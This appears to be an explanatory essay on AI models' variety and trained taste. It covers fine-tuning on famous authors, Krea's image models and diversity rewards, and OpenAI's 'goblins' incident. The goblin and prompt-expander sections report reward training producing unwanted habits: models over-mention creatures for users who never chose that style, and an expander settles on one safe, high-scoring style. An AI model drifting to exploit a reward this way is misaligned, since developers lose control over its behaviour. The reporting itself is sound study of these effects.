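The team first gave four small models questions from three large opinion surveys, along with a description of the kind of person to answer as. For three of the models, the median *R* was between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey. The fourth started out close to 1. For programming problems, the score used the structural similarity of programs instead of exact matches. Two models wrote programs that were more uniform than people's accepted solutions, and the other two wrote programs that were more varied.

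Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the human answers with ordinary SFT. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median *R* was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. On the programming problems, the models moved toward the human level from above and below. But with only a little data, the model that had started close to the human level on the surveys got worse on one of them, where its *R* rose to 2.2 before recovering.

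Their mathematics explains why the error can go either way. Averaged over many training runs,

$$R = 1 + \frac{\text{variance} + \text{squared bias} + 2\,p\cdot b}{C(\text{people})}$$

where *p* is the list of people's probabilities and *b* is the model's average error on each answer. The first two terms can't be negative, so they push toward uniformity. The last is negative when the model underrates the answers people give most often, and it can outweigh the other two. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the people's answers to the model's. A divergence of 0.01, for example, allows a gap of no more than 0.1. SFT on enough human answers therefore has to bring the amount of variety close to the human level, if the model fits them well.

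That guarantee doesn't extend to preference training, which aims for high-scoring answers rather than the people's own distribution. More preference data would only bring the model closer to an optimum that exaggerates majorities. An *R* of 1 also doesn't mean that the model gives the right answers. A model that writes the thief 60% of the time and the river 40% has exactly the right amount of variety for this group but the wrong favorite.

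The human level of variety may not be the best target either. Half of the human-written mathematics problems asked for a computation, and Tan and colleagues consider that curriculum already too narrow. For metaphors about time, the human level is unknown because Schaeffer and colleagues had to discard the human answers they collected.

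## Training a distinctive taste that users still want

A model that draws on fifty clichés about time is varied but has no taste. Another might build every metaphor from kitchen work ("time is a pan left to soak") and score poorly on measures of variety, yet some readers would recognize and like its style.

Several researchers and companies have deliberately trained models toward a particular taste. This works well when the taste is that of one admired author. It is less clear that this works for a product with many kinds of users. When OpenAI trained a playful personality, goblins also appeared in answers to people who had never chosen that personality.

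### What success would require

Taste doesn't confine a writer to one subject. A novelist can write about a lighthouse and then a moon base, and choose the same kinds of sentence for both. So a model with a trained taste should meet three conditions:

- Readers who know some of its work can recognize more of it, on new subjects and without a label.
- The intended users prefer it to a good alternative in a blind comparison.
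- When a user asks for something different, the model provides it and drops the habits of its usual style.

A model can easily meet one condition and fail the others. One that ended every answer with a pun would be recognizable, but users might not want the puns. A bland compromise can win approval without being distinctive. A model with no preferences meets the requirement to drop them on request only because it has none.

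Training a firm default can also weaken a model's ability to do anything else. Dierking and colleagues saw this with cultural values, but further training largely restored that ability. It therefore seems possible to train a model that has a firm taste but can still depart from it when users ask, although their experiment didn't involve taste.

### One author at a time

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (October 2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested whether a model can write in a voice that readers recognize and admire. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. Language models and graduates of leading American master's programs in creative writing then wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in each author's style, following a detailed description of the content.

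Readers saw one human excerpt and one model excerpt without knowing which was which. They chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The 28 expert readers were the same graduates, though nobody judged their own work. The other 516 readers were college-educated people recruited online. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgments.

The researchers tested the models under two conditions. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the experts' instructions and a few examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate ChatGPT model for each of 30 authors on that author's complete works.

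| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: share choosing the model | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Lay readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Lay readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 favors the model. These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them, because each one divides the odds of choosing the model's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If a share *p* of choices go to the model, the ratio is

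$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A share of 74% means odds of 2.85 to 1, which gives about 8.1 when squared. The shares for fine-tuned models come from the study, and those for prompted models follow from the same formula. The experts chose the human excerpt about two and a half to three times as often as the prompted model's, though Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this as a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing.

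Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both style and quality. The reversal was large for style but modest for quality, where the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 52 to 63%. Even so, the experts' agreement about which excerpt was better written rose from 0.41 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means the model clearly won some pairs and clearly lost others, with somewhat more wins than losses.

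Lay readers hardly agreed about quality, with agreement scores of 0.08 for prompted models and 0.12 for fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes, though inattentive reading would also lower agreement.

Lay readers chose the prompted models' prose slightly more often than the experts' prose, so a company that relied only on ordinary users' votes could conclude that nothing needed fixing. But lay readers chose the fine-tuned models' prose over human writing even more often, so their approval of a standard style doesn't mean they would reject a more distinctive one. The comparison is indirect, because readers never saw a prompted excerpt next to a fine-tuned one.

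Chakrabarty and colleagues also tried to find out what the experts had disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The odds that an expert would choose a prompted excerpt were about six times lower at the top of the detector's scale than at the bottom. Measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, explained only 16.4% of that effect. Most of what put the experts off is therefore still unidentified, and removing clichés would probably not have been enough to win them over.

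These results also suggest that an assistant's house style is fairly easy to replace. ChatGPT had already been through preference training, and the median cost of fine-tuning it on one author and generating 100,000 words was $81. Having more published text by an author didn't lead to a better model, at least within the range studied. With all readers pooled, the fine-tuned model significantly outperformed the human writers in quality for 21 of the 30 authors, but for six authors fine-tuning did not raise the models' success on quality.

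The human writers in the contest were imitating somebody else's voice and might do better in their own. A 450-word excerpt can't show whether a voice lasts for a whole novel. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may need less help to avoid their default style.

The study also didn't test whether a model can set its trained taste aside on request, such as whether one fine-tuned on Rushdie can write plainly. It supports only the claims that readers can recognize the taste and approve of it. Each model learned its taste from a writer critics already admired, but a company that wants a new taste has no complete works to train on. Training on existing works raises a copyright question, because the study's results bear on whether AI writing harms the market for the books it learned from.

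### Raters who share one taste

Developers of image generators have faced the same problem without an author to copy. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes an "AI look" of shiny, bright pictures with waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. On July 31, 2025, Krea, which makes image-creation tools, released the weights of FLUX.1 Krea, an image generator meant to avoid that look. Black Forest Labs, which develops the Flux family, supplied the base model.

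In an explanation quoted in the blog post, Krea argues that developers concentrated on technical problems, such as rendering text and following complicated prompts, and neglected style. It also blames the scoring models that developers use to select training images. Krea found that one popular scorer, LAION Aesthetics, was biased toward pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. A team that selects images with this scorer builds those preferences into its model before any rater has compared two outputs.

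Krea's main argument is that more data from more raters helps with goals that have a right answer, such as correct anatomy or legible text, but that mixing people's tastes is "almost adversarial" for aesthetics. It imagines one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. A model could learn to please either of them, but their combined preferences are "not biased enough to make either party happy".

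The formula for the best solution to the RLHF objective supports this, with a qualification. Suppose half of the raters rank fashion photographs first, half rank minimalist drawings first, and everyone ranks something in between second. Every comparison among the three is then a tie, so preference training leaves the model's original style unchanged. With a third camp, the in-between style begins to win, as in the earlier example of a compromise that displaces everyone's favorite. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's work, describes such compromises as having simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and a narrow range of color.

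Krea therefore used raters who shared one aesthetic. According to the same notes, fewer than a million carefully chosen images were enough to improve the model substantially in post-training. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes the method as deliberate mode collapse, in which pretraining covers as many kinds of image as possible and post-training compresses them into one style. Most researchers who study homogenization treat that compression as a defect.

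The weak point in Krea's argument is that the two imagined users could say what they want. If one types "fashion photograph" and the other "minimalist line drawing", the model can learn from both sets of ratings without averaging them, because the prompts distinguish them. Mixing tastes does harm mainly when the prompt doesn't specify a style. Many prompts probably don't, since people often describe a subject but say little about how it should look.

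Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model matched FLUX1.1 [pro], one of the company's closed models, in human preference tests, but gives no figures. For a model with a strong taste, a tie could mean that raters were indifferent between the two models, or that half loved the Krea pictures and half hated them. In the second case, Krea would have succeeded with the users it wanted.

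The blogger ran a small test of whether the taste was recognizable. Vague prompts such as "Create a portrait of a beautiful person" didn't work, because the models then differed mostly in what they drew. So the blogger had Claude describe three photographs in detail and gave the descriptions to FLUX.1 Krea and to OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI's pictures were glossier, and its picture of a cat followed the description more closely, but the blogger much preferred Krea's cat. One person's view of three labeled pairs is weak evidence, but the method is good because fixing the content makes it easier to see what style a model adds.

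Some independent evidence suggests that FLUX.1 Krea can depart from its taste on request. When Guo and colleagues asked image generators for deliberately unattractive pictures, FLUX.1 Krea, which was tuned to one team's taste, did better than the other Flux models, including those tuned to broader preferences. This may be because Krea's team already tolerated grain, blur and harsh light, in which case the model might still do poorly when asked for images its own raters would have disliked.

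### From one taste to a range

Less than a year later, Krea had changed its aim. In June 2026, Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, described an image generator that should cover many styles and help users move between them, in place of a single polished default. A product post from Krea says the company wants AI to be an "unopinionated" medium, the opposite of the word Black Forest Labs had used to advertise FLUX.1 Krea. (The company's newer Krea 3 is for editing images.)

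Sangwu Lee, the report's first author, explained the reasoning in a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarizes. Large commercial systems are reliable, but reliability can favor familiar compositions, such as an average-looking person in the center of the frame. Lee regards this narrowing as mode collapse.

Krea's effort to preserve range began with the pretraining images. Lee and colleagues used quality scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, not to show the model more of the high-scoring ones, because blur or softness can be a deliberate artistic choice. They also argue that unattractive pictures with accurate captions are useful, because a model trained on captioned flaws can later avoid them. They excluded AI-generated images because they found that even a small proportion biased the model's output.

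The later stages are more selective. For SFT, the team used a small set of hand-picked, attractive images. Preference training then had a large stage with synthetic pairs and a final stage with only human judgments, all made by people inside the company who knew the model's strengths and quirks. The team trained an aesthetic reward model on the preference data and used it in reinforcement learning, alongside rewards for following the prompt, rendering text correctly and avoiding malformed limbs. So a fairly small group of people still shaped Krea 2's default taste, though the model can now do more beyond it.

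Preference training put that range at risk because the DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected images. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making both images less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Lee and colleagues observed this across different sets of preference data. The model drifted from what it had learned in pretraining and eventually produced visible artifacts. The researchers added a term to the loss to limit the drift.

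Krea used a separate language model, called the prompt expander, to rewrite short prompts as detailed descriptions. Users tend to type only a few words, while the image generator was trained on long captions. Krea trained the expander with reinforcement learning, using the quality of the resulting images as part of the reward. Lee and colleagues report that such expanders can settle on one safe style that scores well.

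To fix this, they generated a group of images for each prompt, used an embedding model to measure how different the images were, and rewarded the difference. When they gradually reduced this reward during training, the variety quickly collapsed once the reward's weight became too small, so they kept the reward on throughout.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the collapse could be sudden. Suppose a group of images in the house style scores 0.9 for quality and 0 for variety, while a mixed group scores 0.7 for quality and 0.5 for variety. If *w* is the weight on variety, the mixed group earns more only when

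$$0.7 + 0.5w > 0.9$$

which means *w* has to be above 0.4. Just below that value, the house style is the better choice for every prompt like this one.

Krea's experience suggests that better raters alone would not solve the problem. The company set out to avoid a house style and had its own people judge the images, yet its prompt expander would have developed one without a constant diversity reward. Lee and colleagues call this experiment brief and give no measurements for it, and it involved only the expander, not the image generator. The diversity reward also measures only how much images differ, so taste still has to come from the quality rewards.

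Krea built a system of style references for users who want a particular look. A user uploads one or more images, and the system applies their style to a new subject without copying what they depict. An image can convey aspects of style that most people would struggle to describe. Users can also blend several references, set the strength of each, and control how much a batch of pictures should vary.

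Lee and colleagues cite Krea 2's place in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for image generators as evidence that people like the results. The ranking indicates general quality, but it doesn't show whether the artists and designers Krea had in mind prefer the model or find the range they were promised.

### The goblins

ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including one called "Nerdy". For this personality, OpenAI instructed the model to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI also trained its models with a reward for carrying out the personality well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how this reward led the models to mention goblins too often.

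After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming until GPT-5.4, when it became much larger. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses.

The company then compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward scored the answers with creatures higher. The reward may have responded to the playful tone of those answers rather than the creatures. This makes little difference to training, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely.

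OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The company attributes this to a loop in which playful answers earn more reward, some of those answers contain goblins, and developers reuse the answers as SFT examples for later training. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

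A loop like that can turn a slight preference into a conspicuous habit. As a made-up example, suppose one answer in a thousand mentions a goblin, and such answers get a reward 0.1 higher than others. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a goblin by *e*, or about 2.7. If the next model learns to imitate those answers and then goes through the same training, the odds multiply by *e* again. After three rounds, about one answer in fifty mentions a goblin, even though the preference in each round was slight.

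OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Although GPT-5.5 launched without the personality, it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding agent.

This is better evidence of a cause than the search for Elias and his lighthouse, because OpenAI could inspect the reward itself. But it isn't a controlled experiment, since OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data in the same cleanup, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

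The goblins were recognizable, but a recurring word isn't much of a taste. The habit also failed the condition of giving way to other requests, since it appeared for users who had never chosen the personality. It also shows how reward training can make a model more repetitive even when the goal is a livelier style.

A trait at OpenAI spread where nobody wanted it, but some researchers complain that traits developers do want often fail to spread. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

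The two observations conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI reports that mentions rose by a similar *proportion* with and without the Nerdy instructions, but the starting rates were very different. If the rate went from 1% to 10% with the instructions and from 0.01% to 0.1% without them, both would have risen tenfold, and the habit would still be concentrated in responses with the instructions. Two-thirds of all goblin mentions did come from that small share of responses.

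The traits are different too. A goblin fits into a metaphor about almost anything. Honesty or courage requires a different action in each situation, so a model has more to learn before the trait appears everywhere. If taste works the same way, its surface habits may spread more easily than the judgment behind them. A model trained on a witty essayist might use the essayist's favorite words in medical advice and still make jokes where they are unwelcome. Extending the argument to taste is a guess, because Lindsey was writing about alignment, not style. A developer could check by testing a trained taste both where it should appear and where it shouldn't.

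### Whose approval counts

Experts and lay readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues disagreed about the prompted models' prose. If all 544 readers counted equally, about 56% of the choices on quality would favor the models, which would look like a modest success and hide the experts' dislike. A developer who serves both novelists and casual readers should report each group's choices separately.

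Many people who ask a chatbot for a story want something generic, so experts shouldn't necessarily decide how models write. Experts may also agree because they had similar training. The experts in this study came from a small set of leading writing programs, and if every AI company sought their approval, the companies' models might converge on the kind of fiction those programs teach. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned excerpts to human writing, which suggests that developers don't always have to choose between pleasing experts and pleasing other readers. But one result with famous authors' voices doesn't guarantee that a new taste would please everyone.

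A blind comparison of two passages, like a single preference label, can't show whether readers will tire of a style after seeing it repeatedly. OpenAI notes that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. Readers probably tire of a strong taste faster than a bland one, because they notice its patterns sooner. To measure lasting approval, a developer would have to let people use a model for several weeks before asking whether they would keep it.

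### One strong default in place of another

FLUX.1 Krea gives users who type short prompts Krea's look instead of the usual AI look, but each user may see as little variety as before. Variety increases if many developers train models on different tastes, because people can then get something new by switching models. The thirty fine-tuned author models offer this kind of variety as a collection, even if each one writes in only one voice.

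*The rise of opinionated models* predicts that animation studios and production companies will build models with distinctive tastes for their own use as post-training gets cheaper. A training cost of $81 per author makes this plausible for writing. The essay also argues that strong tastes are more honest because they make it obvious that a model reflects its developers' choices. An averaged style also reflects choices, but it can pass for neutral.

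But distinctive defaults may not stay distinctive. One model's habits can pass to its successor, as the goblins did, or to other companies' models through the web. Krea excluded AI-generated pictures partly to guard against this. If one opinionated model dominated and others imitated it, its taste would become a cliché too.

### Letting users choose

Selectable styles are a form of steerable pluralism, so users don't have to accept anyone else's taste. But someone still decides which style people get if they don't choose one, and most people may not. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for only one response in forty, although users could also choose other personalities. Similarly, according to the blog post, only a small group of enthusiasts and professionals will learn to write prompts that avoid the AI look in images.

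Choosing a style also works only if the model can produce it. Krea trained a separate system to follow reference images. The obvious equivalent for prose is to describe a voice in the prompt and include a few examples, which is roughly what Chakrabarty and colleagues did with the prompted models. Experts chose the resulting excerpts less than 30% of the time. At least for 2024 models, a style that satisfied experts had to come from training.

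How a developer stores the styles also matters. ChatGPT's personalities shared one model, so a reward meant for one could affect the rest. Fine-tuning one model on Han Kang doesn't affect a separate model fine-tuned on Salman Rushdie, unless a developer later trains one on the other's output. Separate models, or small add-ons that leave the main model unchanged, would let a company offer strong tastes without imposing them on everyone. The company would have to maintain and test each one, and it would still need a default for users who type only "Write a metaphor about time."
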